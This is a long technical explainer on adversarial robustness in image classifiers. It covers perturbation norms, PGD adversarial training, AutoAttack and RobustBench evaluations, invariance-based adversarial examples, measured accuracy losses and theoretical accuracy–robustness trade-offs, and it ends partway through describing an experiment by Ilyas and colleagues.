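# Adversarial robustness, standard accuracy and invariance to label-changing edits

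## What do robustness, accuracy and invariance mean for a classifier?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as the digits from 0 to 9. Adversarial robustness is how reliably the classifier stays correct when someone deliberately makes a small change to the picture. Neural networks are very accurate on ordinary pictures, but without special training their adversarial robustness is very poor. Changes too faint for a person to notice can turn a correct answer into a confident wrong one. Researchers call these altered pictures adversarial examples.

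The most successful remedy so far is adversarial training, in which the network learns from altered pictures that carry their original labels. It is only partly effective, and networks trained this way usually make more mistakes on unaltered pictures. They can also become too insensitive to changes, returning the old label even after someone has edited a picture so much that people would label it differently. How large these side effects are, and whether anyone can avoid them, depends a good deal on what counts as a small change and on who decides which label is correct.

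### Perturbations, norms and budgets

An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers. Many experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten classes, such as frogs, horses and ships. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. The classifier uses these numbers to compute one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. A perturbation, written δ, is a second list of 3,072 numbers that an attacker adds to the first.

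Limiting the attacker requires a measure of how large δ is, and the field mostly uses three norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ0 norm, which is not strictly a norm, is the number of values that changed. If an attacker changes four values from 120, 64, 200 and 31 to 128, 64, 196 and 31, the perturbation has an ℓ∞ size of 8, an ℓ0 size of 2 and an ℓ2 size of √(8² + 4²), or about 8.9.

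The perturbation budget, ε, is the maximum size of the attacker's perturbation. The most common budget is an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, written as a fraction because papers usually rescale pixel values from the range 0 to 255 to the range 0 to 1. On the original scale, the attacker can raise or lower each value by up to 8, so a value of 120 can end anywhere from 112 to 128. The attacker can change all 3,072 values in the image at once, raising some and lowering others.

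An ℓ2 budget permits different changes from an ℓ∞ budget. The usual ℓ2 limit for CIFAR-10 is 0.5 on the rescaled values. An attacker could use all of it to move one value by about 127 steps, or spread it evenly and move each of the 3,072 values by little more than two. Moving every value by eight steps, as the ℓ∞ budget permits, has an ℓ2 size of about 1.74, which is well over the limit. Each budget permits changes that the other forbids, so calling a classifier "robust" means little without stating the norm and the limit.

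None of these norms matches human perception of similarity. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner acknowledge that no distance metric measures it perfectly, but they use all three. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues note that other researchers have instead studied rotations, translations and smooth deformations, and that the right set of perturbations depends on the domain. The norms are useful in practice because they are easy to compute with.

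### Two kinds of accuracy

Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) define robust accuracy in *RobustBench* as the share of inputs on which the classifier predicts the correct class for every perturbation in the permitted set. That set always includes leaving the image unaltered, so robust accuracy can never exceed standard accuracy, but it can be much lower. In a late-2020 table from the public RobustBench leaderboard, an ordinary network classifies 94.78% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly and has a robust accuracy of 0.00% at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

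Croce and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard, even for networks with a single layer. Researchers therefore run attacks and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, which a better attack can lower. A certified defence gives a lower bound by proving, for individual inputs, that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction.

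### Adversarial training and projected gradient descent

Ordinary training adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to make the average loss small. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that is high when the network gives a low probability to the label y of the image x. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the worst permitted version of each image in the place of the image itself:

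min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E stands for the average over pairs of image and label. For a fixed network, the inner maximum is the highest loss that any perturbation within the budget can produce. The outer minimum searches for parameters that keep this loss low. If the whole expression came close to zero, no permitted attack would fool the network, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. This made the approach more appealing than earlier defences, which tended to counter one known attack at a time. The label y stays the same however δ changes x.

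The inner maximum is the hard part because the loss has many separate peaks within the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) climbs one of them. It is called descent because it descends on the negative of the loss. For an ℓ∞ budget, it works as follows.

1. Add a random perturbation within the budget to the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives, for every pixel value, whether raising it would raise or lower the loss.
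3. Move every value by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project: wherever a value has left the permitted range, set it to the nearest permitted value.
5. Repeat from the second step.

For their CIFAR-10 network, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, on a scale from 0 to 255. If a pixel value was 120 in the original image, starts at a randomly chosen 117, and the loss keeps rising as the value increases, five steps bring it to 127. The sixth step raises it to 129, and the projection reduces it to 128. The seventh step also ends at 128.

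Step 3 uses only the sign of the gradient because, if the loss were linear, the worst perturbation would push every value to the edge of its range. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, does this in a single step. Real losses aren't linear, so that step can miss the worst perturbation. Networks trained on single-step attacks with a large budget can also overfit to them, and Mądry and colleagues found that such networks had no robustness to PGD.

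Adversarial training alternates between the two halves of the formula. It attacks a batch of images, keeps their original labels, updates the parameters on the attacked batch, and moves on to the next batch. Danskin's theorem, a classical result, gives some reason to expect this to work, since under smoothness conditions a descent step using the gradient at the inner maximum also lowers the outer objective. Common networks break those conditions, and PGD finds the maximum only approximately. The main support for the method is experimental, as the loss on attacked images fell steadily in training runs on both digits and photographs. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that an iteration with the now usual ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

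PGD may not come close to the true worst case. Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the peaks it reached in the loss were nearly equal in height. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Taking more steps did help, though, as their CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from 56.1% under the single-step attack to 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

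### AutoAttack and RobustBench

PGD proved unreliable for evaluating the defences that other groups later proposed. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace its failures partly to the fixed step size and partly to the usual loss. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant leaves every prediction unchanged, but it brings the probability of the top class so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of the loss to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, and the network looks robust. One published CIFAR-10 defence had this problem, and dividing its scores by a constant was enough to give a much more accurate estimate of its robustness.

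Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that evaluators would not have to make such choices. It combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with the usual loss and one with a loss that stays the same when the scores are rescaled. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, needs only the model's outputs, not its gradients. The attacks run in sequence, each on the images for which the earlier ones failed, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. For all but two of more than 50 models from 35 papers, AutoAttack produced a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. Croce and Hein present it only as a minimum test for new defences, which is probably right.

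RobustBench applies AutoAttack to published models under fixed budgets of 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. It excludes models that have zero gradients, make random choices or run an optimisation loop at prediction time. Croce and colleagues argue that these features mostly make attacks fail without making the model more robust. If another attack reduces a model's accuracy more than AutoAttack does, the leaderboard also shows that lower accuracy.

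Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counts 186 robust models across four of its rankings. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in ℓ∞ has a standard accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%. Out of a hundred test images, it misclassifies about six without an attack and another eighteen after one, and it still classifies about seventy-five correctly after all of AutoAttack's attacks.

### When the correct label changes

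All of these figures are based on the dataset's labels. An altered image is not in the dataset, so its label must come from elsewhere. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) introduces an oracle, O, which assigns to any input its true label, or the symbol ⊥ if it has none (such as a scribble that nobody could read as a digit). In practice, the oracle is a group of people who look at the images and label them.

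In the broadest definition, an adversarial example is any attacker-created input on which the classifier f and the oracle O disagree. This definition is hard to use because someone would have to consult the oracle about every candidate. Tramèr and colleagues therefore define two narrower kinds. Both start with an input x that the model classifies correctly, meaning f(x) = O(x), and an altered input x′ within the budget, meaning ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

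- x′ is a **sensitivity-based adversarial example** if f(x′) ≠ f(x). The prediction has changed, and the definition presumes that the true label has not.
- x′ is an **invariance-based adversarial example** if f(x′) = f(x) while O(x′) ≠ O(x) and O(x′) ≠ ⊥. The true label has changed to another real class, and the prediction has not.

A function is invariant to a change if the change doesn't affect its output. Tsipras and colleagues describe robustness as invariance, and robust training as a way to build chosen invariances into a model. These invariances are desirable as long as the changes don't matter to people either. A model is excessively invariant when its output stays the same despite a change that does matter to people.

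The standard example comes from MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 grayscale images of handwritten digits. Tramèr and colleagues change 20 of the 784 pixels in an image of a 3 so that it looks like a 5. A network that answers "3" for both images is right about the first and wrong about the second. An attack that searches for changed predictions will miss this error because the prediction stayed the same.

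The limit on the size of the edit matters because the attack on final predictions would be trivial without it. An attacker could replace an 8 with any other digit that the network misreads as an 8. An earlier definition, by Jacobsen and colleagues, had no limit, but it concerned a network's internal layers.

Robust accuracy compares the prediction on x + δ with y, the label of the original x, for every δ within the budget, and the adversarial training objective does the same. Both assume that no change within the budget alters the true label. Croce and colleagues state that the benchmark relies on budgets from the literature, chosen so that the true label should stay the same. If it does, sensitivity and invariance errors cannot overlap, and invariance-based examples exist only beyond the budget.

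If an allowed edit changes the true label, the robustness score rewards the wrong answer on that input. Suppose that the budget permits 20 changed pixels, and that this is enough to turn a 3 into a 5. A network that still answers "3" gets credit for robustness, while a network that correctly switches to "5" is marked wrong. Adversarial training would push the second network towards the first one's answer.

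The assumption must fail when the attacker's budget is large enough. Mądry and colleagues observed that an attacker who may change every pixel value by more than half the scale can turn any picture into the same uniform grey. The assumption can also fail at commonly used budgets. Bartoldson and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image of a horse that people no longer call a horse after an attack within 8/255.

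Some recent work adds the missing condition to the definition. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025), a perturbation is adversarial only if it leaves the true label unchanged, so the 3 that has become a 5 does not qualify. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) distinguishes "consistent" attacks, which also preserve the true label, from inconsistent ones, and the usual robust error from an error that counts only consistent attacks. These definitions are cleaner, but applying either one to photographs still requires someone who knows the true label of every altered image.

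Adversarial training can therefore reduce a classifier's accuracy on two kinds of input, and each loss is measured differently. On ordinary inputs, the dataset supplies the labels, and the loss is the difference in standard accuracy between a robust model and a comparable model trained without attacks. On inputs edited so that their true label changes, the dataset has no correct labels, and robust accuracy counts the original label as correct even though it is now wrong. Measuring this loss requires having people label the edited images.

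## How much accuracy do robust models lose, and what else suffers?

A paper on a new robust model normally reports its standard and robust accuracy, but seldom the accuracy of a comparable model trained without attacks. Without that comparison, a standard accuracy of 84% could mean a loss of two points or ten. Bunzel made the comparison for four RobustBench rankings: two for CIFAR-10, one for ImageNet and one for CIFAR-100, which has similar small photographs to CIFAR-10 but 100 classes.

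### The gap to ordinary models

Bunzel subtracted the accuracy of several ordinary models from that of each robust one. One ordinary model was the most accurate for the dataset on Papers with Code, a public collection of published results. Another had the same architecture as the robust model, or a similar one if he found no published figure for the same architecture. The table gives the mean losses in percentage points.

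| Ranking | Robust models | Loss against the best ordinary model | Loss against the same or a similar architecture | Loss against exactly the same architecture | Ten most robust models against the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 21.2 |
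| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 13.1 |

Robust models are less accurate than ordinary ones whichever reference is used, but the size of the loss varies a lot with the reference. On CIFAR-100, the best ordinary model reaches 96.08% accuracy, while an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 (an image network named for its depth and width) reaches 80.75%. These two models differ by 15 points with neither of them adversarially trained, and comparing a robust model with the best one adds that difference to the apparent loss from robustness. On ImageNet, the mean loss is 17.9 points against the best ordinary model and 9.5 against the median one. The best model is the right reference for someone choosing between a robust classifier and the most accurate one available, but comparing networks of the same architecture is a better way to measure the effect of adversarial training itself.

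Even within one architecture, the loss can't be stated exactly. Bunzel takes 96.0% as the CIFAR-10 accuracy of an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, while RobustBench lists one with 94.78%. The best-ranked robust model with this architecture has a standard accuracy of 92.16%, which is 3.8 or 2.6 points lower, depending on the baseline. Both figures are probably too low, because the robust model also trained on 20 million synthetic images.

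The averages also include some unusual models. The least accurate CIFAR-10 entry, at 44.73%, is a small five-layer network trained so that its robustness can be proved. Four other entries have a robust accuracy below 2% under AutoAttack and a standard accuracy between 89% and 94%, so they lost some accuracy and gained almost no robustness. This is one reason to look at the ten most robust models separately. On CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ budget, their mean accuracy loss relative to the best ordinary model is about half that of the whole ranking. Relative to the median ordinary model, they lose about five points in each of the CIFAR-10 rankings and on ImageNet, and 15 on CIFAR-100.

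Robust models have become more accurate over time. On CIFAR-10, those published in 2019 had a mean standard accuracy of 86.99%, 12.4 points below that year's best ordinary model. The gap was 6.3 points in 2023 and 8.1 in 2024. On ImageNet, it shrank from 25.0 points in 2019 to 13.7 in 2024. The narrowing on CIFAR-10 depends on the starting year, though. The only robust model from 2018, by Mądry and colleagues, has a standard accuracy of 87.14%, 6.4 points below the 93.57% of the best ordinary model at the time. That gap is nearly the same as the one in 2023, because ordinary models improved by about as much as robust ones in between.

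The architecture comparison has several weaknesses. Of the 184 matches, 94 are proxies, such as an ordinary WideResNet-40-8 in place of a WideResNet-70-16. Excluding the proxies changes the CIFAR-100 loss most, from 17.5 to 14.0 points, but leaves only ten models for that dataset. Bunzel compiled the ordinary accuracies alone, from publications and model collections, and did not retrain the networks under one procedure. For ImageNet he used accuracies from the original training recipes, and newer recipes for the same networks would probably have made the losses larger. Some of his figure captions also contradict his tables. One caption puts every robust CIFAR-10 model below 64% standard accuracy, but their mean in the tables is 87.49%. The tables are more likely to be right because they agree with the RobustBench entries.

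### The strongest models

In April 2026, RobustBench's top-ranked CIFAR-10 model was a network trained by Bartoldson and colleagues, with a standard accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. Adding an operation called MeanSparse to the trained network gives the highest AutoAttack result, 75.28%, but the modified model may not be the most robust. An attack adapted to MeanSparse reduces its robust accuracy to 73.10%, so RobustBench ranked it second. No entry in that ranking was from 2025 or 2026.

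In a newer result from outside the leaderboard, Wu, Song and colleagues reported 95.76% standard and 74.97% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025). Their model is a vision transformer, a network that divides the image into patches and learns how the patches relate to each other. Its standard accuracy is higher than that of the ordinary WideResNet on RobustBench, but making it robust may still have lowered its accuracy. An ordinary transformer with otherwise the same training might score higher, and the best ordinary model reaches 99.5%.

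Much of the improvement came from synthetic images. Wu and colleagues trained a smaller transformer on different mixtures of real and generated images. With the CIFAR-10 training set alone, it had a standard accuracy of 77.16% and classified 56.85% of the test images correctly under a 40-step PGD attack. When nine tenths of the training images were generated, the figures rose to 94.40% and 73.77%. Adversarial training can therefore reduce accuracy far more in a model with little data than in the best models.

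Combining an ordinary network with a robust one also reduces the loss. The first entry in RobustBench's CIFAR-100 ranking has a standard accuracy of 75.22% and a robust accuracy of 42.66%. MixedNUTS, a combined classifier, has a standard accuracy of 83.08%, almost eight points higher, and a robust accuracy of 41.80%, less than one point lower. However, it has to run two networks for every prediction.

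Bunzel reports that the leading robust model on ImageNet has a standard accuracy of 78.80% and a robust accuracy of 62.12%, while the best ordinary model has a standard accuracy of 91.0%. The robust model also uses MeanSparse. The 62.12% may be somewhat too high, because adapted attacks lowered the results of the MeanSparse models on CIFAR-10 by two to three points.

### How the loss grows with the budget

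The models in these rankings differ in architecture, data and training method all at once. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* has a cleaner comparison. For *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020), researchers trained the same kind of network on ImageNet many times, always with a three-step attack, and changed only the budget. For ResNet-50, a widely used image network, they obtained these standard accuracies:

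| ℓ∞ budget during training | Standard accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.5/255 | 73.73% |
| 1/255 | 72.05% |
| 2/255 | 69.10% |
| 4/255 | 63.86% |
| 8/255 | 54.53% |

Raising the budget from 4/255 to 8/255 lowers accuracy by another nine points. The loss per extra 1/255 shrinks from about three and a half points at the low end of the table to a little over two at the high end.

A wide ResNet's accuracy fell from 76.97% without attacks to 73.41% with an ℓ2 budget of 1 and 60.94% with a budget of 5. A budget of 5 spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image would change each value by only about three steps out of 255. Very small budgets did no harm. Accuracy was slightly higher at a budget of 0.03, at 77.26%, but a difference of 0.3 points could easily be chance.

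CIFAR-10 shows a similar decline. *SORA* (2026) introduces a form of adversarial training that takes less compute, and its standard accuracy was 87.85% at a budget of 4/255, 79.90% at 8/255, 72.18% at 12/255 and 67.66% at 16/255. High standard accuracy at a large budget can mean that the training failed to produce robustness. ATAS, an older method in the same comparison, kept a standard accuracy of 83.89% at 16/255, but its accuracy under PGD was 8.86%, against 27.12% for SORA.

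A model can be trained at several perturbation budgets at once. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports a WideResNet-28-10 trained on a mixture of budgets that included unaltered images. It reached 94.19% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, 82.62% under attack at 2/255 and 48.27% at 8/255. RobustBench lists a network of the same architecture, trained with extra synthetic images, that has 92.44% standard and 67.31% robust accuracy. Someone concerned mostly with small perturbations can therefore keep nearly all of the standard accuracy, but with much weaker protection at 8/255.

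Adversarial training does not need the full perturbation budget for every image. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) identified the CIFAR-10 training images that their network classified correctly but that an attack of less than 0.8/255 could make it misclassify. Using weaker perturbations on these images during training raised standard accuracy and hardly changed robustness. Weakening the perturbations on the other images instead sharply reduced robustness. At least part of the usual loss of accuracy therefore seems to bring no gain in robustness.

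### Other kinds of perturbation

A model that resists one kind of perturbation may be more vulnerable to another. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) cites experiments in which models more robust to ℓ∞ noise were less robust to rotations and translations, and it proves that this trade-off is unavoidable in a simple artificial task.

In that task, the label is +1 or −1, and each input has one strong feature and many weak ones. Suppose the strong feature has a mean equal to the label and a standard deviation of 0.5, and each of 100 weak features has a mean of 0.2 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that adds up the weak features and predicts the sign of the sum is right 97.7% of the time. But an ℓ∞ attacker who may change every feature by 0.4 can shift the weak features' means from 0.2 to −0.2 times the label, and the same classifier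 is then right only 2.3% of the time.

A classifier that uses only the strong feature holds up much better. The attack reduces that feature's mean from 1 to 0.6, but its sign is still right 88.5% of the time. However, this classifier depends on the strong feature being in a known position. If the features form a grid, like pixels, an attacker who can shift the picture by up to three pixels in each direction can move the strong feature to any of 49 positions and leave a misleading weak one in its place. Such a shift barely changes the sum of the weak features, because the sum doesn't depend on their order. One of the two attackers can therefore defeat the classifier, whichever features it relies on.

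This proof concerns a task built to show the conflict, so it doesn't establish how large the conflict is for photographs. It does show that training can worsen a weakness that a single robustness score doesn't measure. A test with only one norm can also miss worst-case failures. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a test designed to expose such failures, which applies ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks (the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes) to ten models from RobustBench's ℓ∞ ranking, with robust accuracies from 43.21% to 70.69%.

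### Uneven losses between classes

A robust model that loses a few points of accuracy on average can also lose much more on one class. In *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) studied this with two classes whose features follow normal distributions. They used linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. For this case they could calculate the best ordinary and best robust classifiers exactly.

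One example has four strong features, with means of +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and 48 weak features, with means of +0.5 and −0.5. Each feature has a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker can change it by 0.75. The negative class is about 7.4 times as common as the positive one. The best ordinary classifier uses all 52 features and misclassifies fewer than 0.1% of inputs from either class. The best robust classifier ignores the weak features because the attacker can reverse the signs of their means. The attacker can also shrink the strong features' means from ±1 to ±0.25, which leaves those features as poor evidence of the class.

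With such poor evidence, the robust classifier relies more on how common each class is and moves its threshold towards the rare class. In this example, the threshold ends up exactly at the mean of the rare class, so on unaltered inputs the classifier gets half of the rare class wrong but fewer than 0.1% of the common one. Its overall accuracy is about 94%, which hides the high error rate on the rare class. If the two classes were equally common, the robust classifier would get about 2.3% of each wrong.

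Hu and colleagues prove more generally that, in this model, any imbalance between the classes makes the robust classifier's accuracy more uneven across classes than the ordinary classifier's. The result depends on the normal distributions, and imbalance has a different effect when extreme values are more common. Their experiments on real data suggest that the findings may carry over to nonlinear models. Any unevenness on CIFAR-10 must have another cause, such as some classes being harder to recognise, because every class has the same number of images. Hu and colleagues mention an earlier artificial example in which robustness widened the gap in accuracy between an easier and a harder class.

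### Unfamiliar photographs

Even without an attacker, a classifier in use will receive images that differ from its training data, which researchers call distribution shift. Itazuri, Fukuhara and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?*, trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with and without single-step attacks of a budget slightly above 1/255. They then tested both versions on altered copies of the test images, without further training.

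| Test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.84% | 71.52% |
| Colours reversed | 32.36% | 23.26% |
| Textures replaced by a painting style | 6.90% | 11.08% |

Reversing the colours widened the robust network's disadvantage from about four points to nine. Replacing the textures gave it an advantage, although both networks did badly. It also did better than the ordinary network after repeated passes of a median filter, which removes fine detail and keeps strong outlines. Itazuri and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes a network depend more on shape and less on texture. If so, adversarial training should help when textures change and hurt when telling two classes apart depends on fine detail.

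These alterations are artificial, and robust models lose more accuracy on unusual real photographs. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and their captions, classifies a picture by choosing the class name that fits it best, so it can handle datasets it never trained on. Because training CLIP is expensive, researchers often make a finished model robust with brief adversarial fine-tuning. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) compares two such methods, TeCoA and FARE. Models fine-tuned with either method seem acceptable on ImageNet, but on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that ordinary classifiers tend to get wrong, TeCoA loses about 50 points and FARE about 45. The drop on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects from unusual angles, is about 30 points.

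The losses on unfamiliar photographs probably come from the narrow data used for fine-tuning. *Double Visual Defense* also introduces ΔCLIP, which is trained adversarially from the start on a large and varied collection of images and text. It performs as well as the ordinary CLIP models or better on unaltered pictures, which is the strongest evidence here that robustness doesn't have to bring those losses. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since OpenAI trained its own CLIP on private data that seem to favour certain test sets, including ImageNet-A.

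*Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) reports that CLIP models made robust by the usual fine-tuning did much better than ordinary ones under attack on 13 image datasets, but still lost some accuracy on unaltered images. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) used images and captions from the web instead of a labelled dataset such as ImageNet. Its best model averaged 55.84% accuracy on unaltered images and 38.39% under attack. The attack budget was only 1/255, an eighth of the usual one for CIFAR-10, so robust image-text models remain well behind specialised classifiers.

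### When robust training helps

Some benefits of robust networks appear when they are reused for a new task. *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019) describes training a robust network on ImageNet and reusing it to classify CIFAR images. This was three times as fast as fine-tuning with attacks on the CIFAR images and always gave higher standard accuracy. It usually gave less robustness, but with very few training images per class it was better on every measure. Itazuri and colleagues also found robust networks useful as a starting point for ordinary classification, especially with low-resolution images.

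The conflict between robustness and accuracy disappears for perceptual metrics, which estimate how similar two pictures look to people. Researchers test these metrics by checking whether they agree with human judgements. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that metrics built on robust CLIP models agreed with people more often than those built on ordinary CLIP, both with and without an attack. Under attack, the ordinary versions were almost never right. Adversarial training suppresses patterns that people don't notice, and those patterns are of little use for this task.

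## Can a task make accuracy and robustness incompatible?

For some tasks, no classifier can be both highly accurate and highly robust. Tsipras and colleagues constructed such a task in 2018 and proved that no amount of training data removes the conflict. Whether classifying photographs involves the same conflict is much less clear. The classes in commonly used image datasets seem far enough apart for an accurate and robust classifier to exist, but ordinary networks rely on patterns that an attacker can reverse.

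### A task with an unavoidable trade-off

The label y in this task is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has d + 1 features.

- The strong feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
- Each of the d weak features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

Take p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. A classifier that uses only x₁ is right 95% of the time. The sign of a single weak feature is right only 51.2% of the time, but averaging all 10,000 works far better because most of their noise cancels out. The average has a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 1/√d, or 0.01, so it typically lies three standard deviations from zero on the correct side. Writing Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, the averaging classifier has this accuracy:

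before the attack: Φ(η√d) = Φ(3) ≈ 99.87%

Now suppose that an attacker may change every feature by 2η, or 0.06. Subtracting 2ηy from each weak feature moves its mean from ηy to −ηy, so the average now points to the wrong label:

under attack: Φ(−η√d) = Φ(−3) ≈ 0.13%

A change of 0.06 can't turn a +1 into a −1, so the classifier that uses only x₁ keeps its 95% accuracy. Its standard accuracy is almost five points lower than the averaging classifier's, but its robust accuracy is almost 95 points higher.

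Combining the two kinds of feature doesn't avoid the conflict. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, against an ℓ∞ budget of at least 2η, any classifier with a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

δ · p / (1 − p).

With p = 0.95, robust accuracy is at most 19δ. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. At 95% standard accuracy the limit is also 95%, and the classifier that uses only x₁ reaches it.

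Counting a thousand inputs shows why the theorem holds. The strong feature, x₁, agrees with the label in about 950 of them and disagrees in about 50. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes at most ten mistakes, so it must get at least 40 of those 50 right.

The attack makes the weak features look exactly as they would for the opposite label. An attacked input with label +1 from the group of 950 has x₁ = +1 and weak features typical of −1. An unaltered input with label −1 from the group of 50 has the same features, so the classifier can't tell the two apart. If it correctly answers −1 for at least four fifths of those unaltered inputs, it wrongly answers −1 for at least four fifths of the attacked ones. At most 190 of the 950 remain correct, which is 19% of the thousand. Distributing the ten mistakes differently only lowers the total.

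More data would not remove the conflict, because the theorem covers every classifier, including the most accurate one that could be chosen with complete knowledge of the distribution. Changing the training objective does improve robustness. For a common type of linear classifier and a slightly larger η, Tsipras and colleagues prove that ordinary training on the full distribution gives more than 99% standard accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives p for both.

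Their experiments with real images partly fit this account. On MNIST, adversarial training improved standard accuracy when training images were few, but robust networks became less accurate than ordinary ones as the training set grew. In a simpler test with a linear classifier distinguishing fives from sevens, ordinary training gave weight even to pixels barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation.

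The theorem depends on the strong feature being unreliable. If p were 1, a classifier could use x₁ alone and be perfectly accurate and robust. Useful but fragile features therefore make a trade-off unavoidable only when the robust features are not enough to determine the label.

### How the loss depends on the distribution

A conflict between accuracy and robustness can also cause almost no loss. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban, 2021) studies two classes whose features follow normal distributions, with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary together. When the classes are equally common, the most accurate classifier weights the features by Σ⁻¹μ. The most robust one uses Σ⁻¹(μ − εz), where z has entries between −1 and 1, chosen so that the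 shift εz brings the two classes as close together as the budget ε permits.

For independent features, this formula means that the robust classifier treats every mean as if it were smaller by ε and ignores any feature whose mean is smaller than ε. For example, suppose two features have means of 2 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 1, and ε is 0.5. The ordinary classifier weights them 2 to 1, and the robust classifier weights them 1.5 to 0.5.

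| Classifier | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.73% | 94.12% |
| Robust | 98.66% | 94.31% |

Robustness lowers standard accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point here. Doubling the budget to 1 removes the second feature, and the robust classifier's standard accuracy falls to 97.72%. If both features had a mean of 2, a budget of 0.5 would shrink them equally and leave their relative weights unchanged, so standard accuracy would not fall.

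Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues prove that, with independent features and equally common classes, the two classifiers are the same only if all the nonzero means have the same size, which must be at least ε. They consider this unimaginable in practice, so some trade-off nearly always exists in this family of tasks. But they also prove that the loss grows at most with the square of ε when the budget is small, and that it falls to zero exponentially fast as the classes move apart. If the budget is large enough, a slight class imbalance can lower the robust classifier's standard accuracy even though it makes ordinary classification easier.

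The small-loss result covers only small budgets, so it is consistent with the five-point loss in the task of Tsipras and colleagues. For 10,000 independent features with a mean of 0.03, the result applies up to a budget of 0.015. The attack in their task is four times as large, enough to reverse every weak feature. The loss therefore depends on how the budget compares with the strength of the features that the ordinary classifier uses.

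### Non-robust features in photographs

To apply this to photographs, we need to know whether they contain anything like the weak features. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if this average stays positive when an attacker applies the worst permitted perturbation to every input. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. In the artificial task above, the attack lowers each weak feature's average from 0.03 to −0.03, but lowers the average for x₁ only from 0.90 to 0.84.

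Ilyas and colleagues looked for non-robust features in photographs by building a training set in which almost nothing else could help a network learn.

1. They took a training image, such as a dog, and picked a target class at random, such as cat.
2. They perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat.
3. They labelled the result "cat", although a person would still see a dog.
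4. They trained a new network on these images and labels.
5. They tested the new network on unaltered images with their correct labels.

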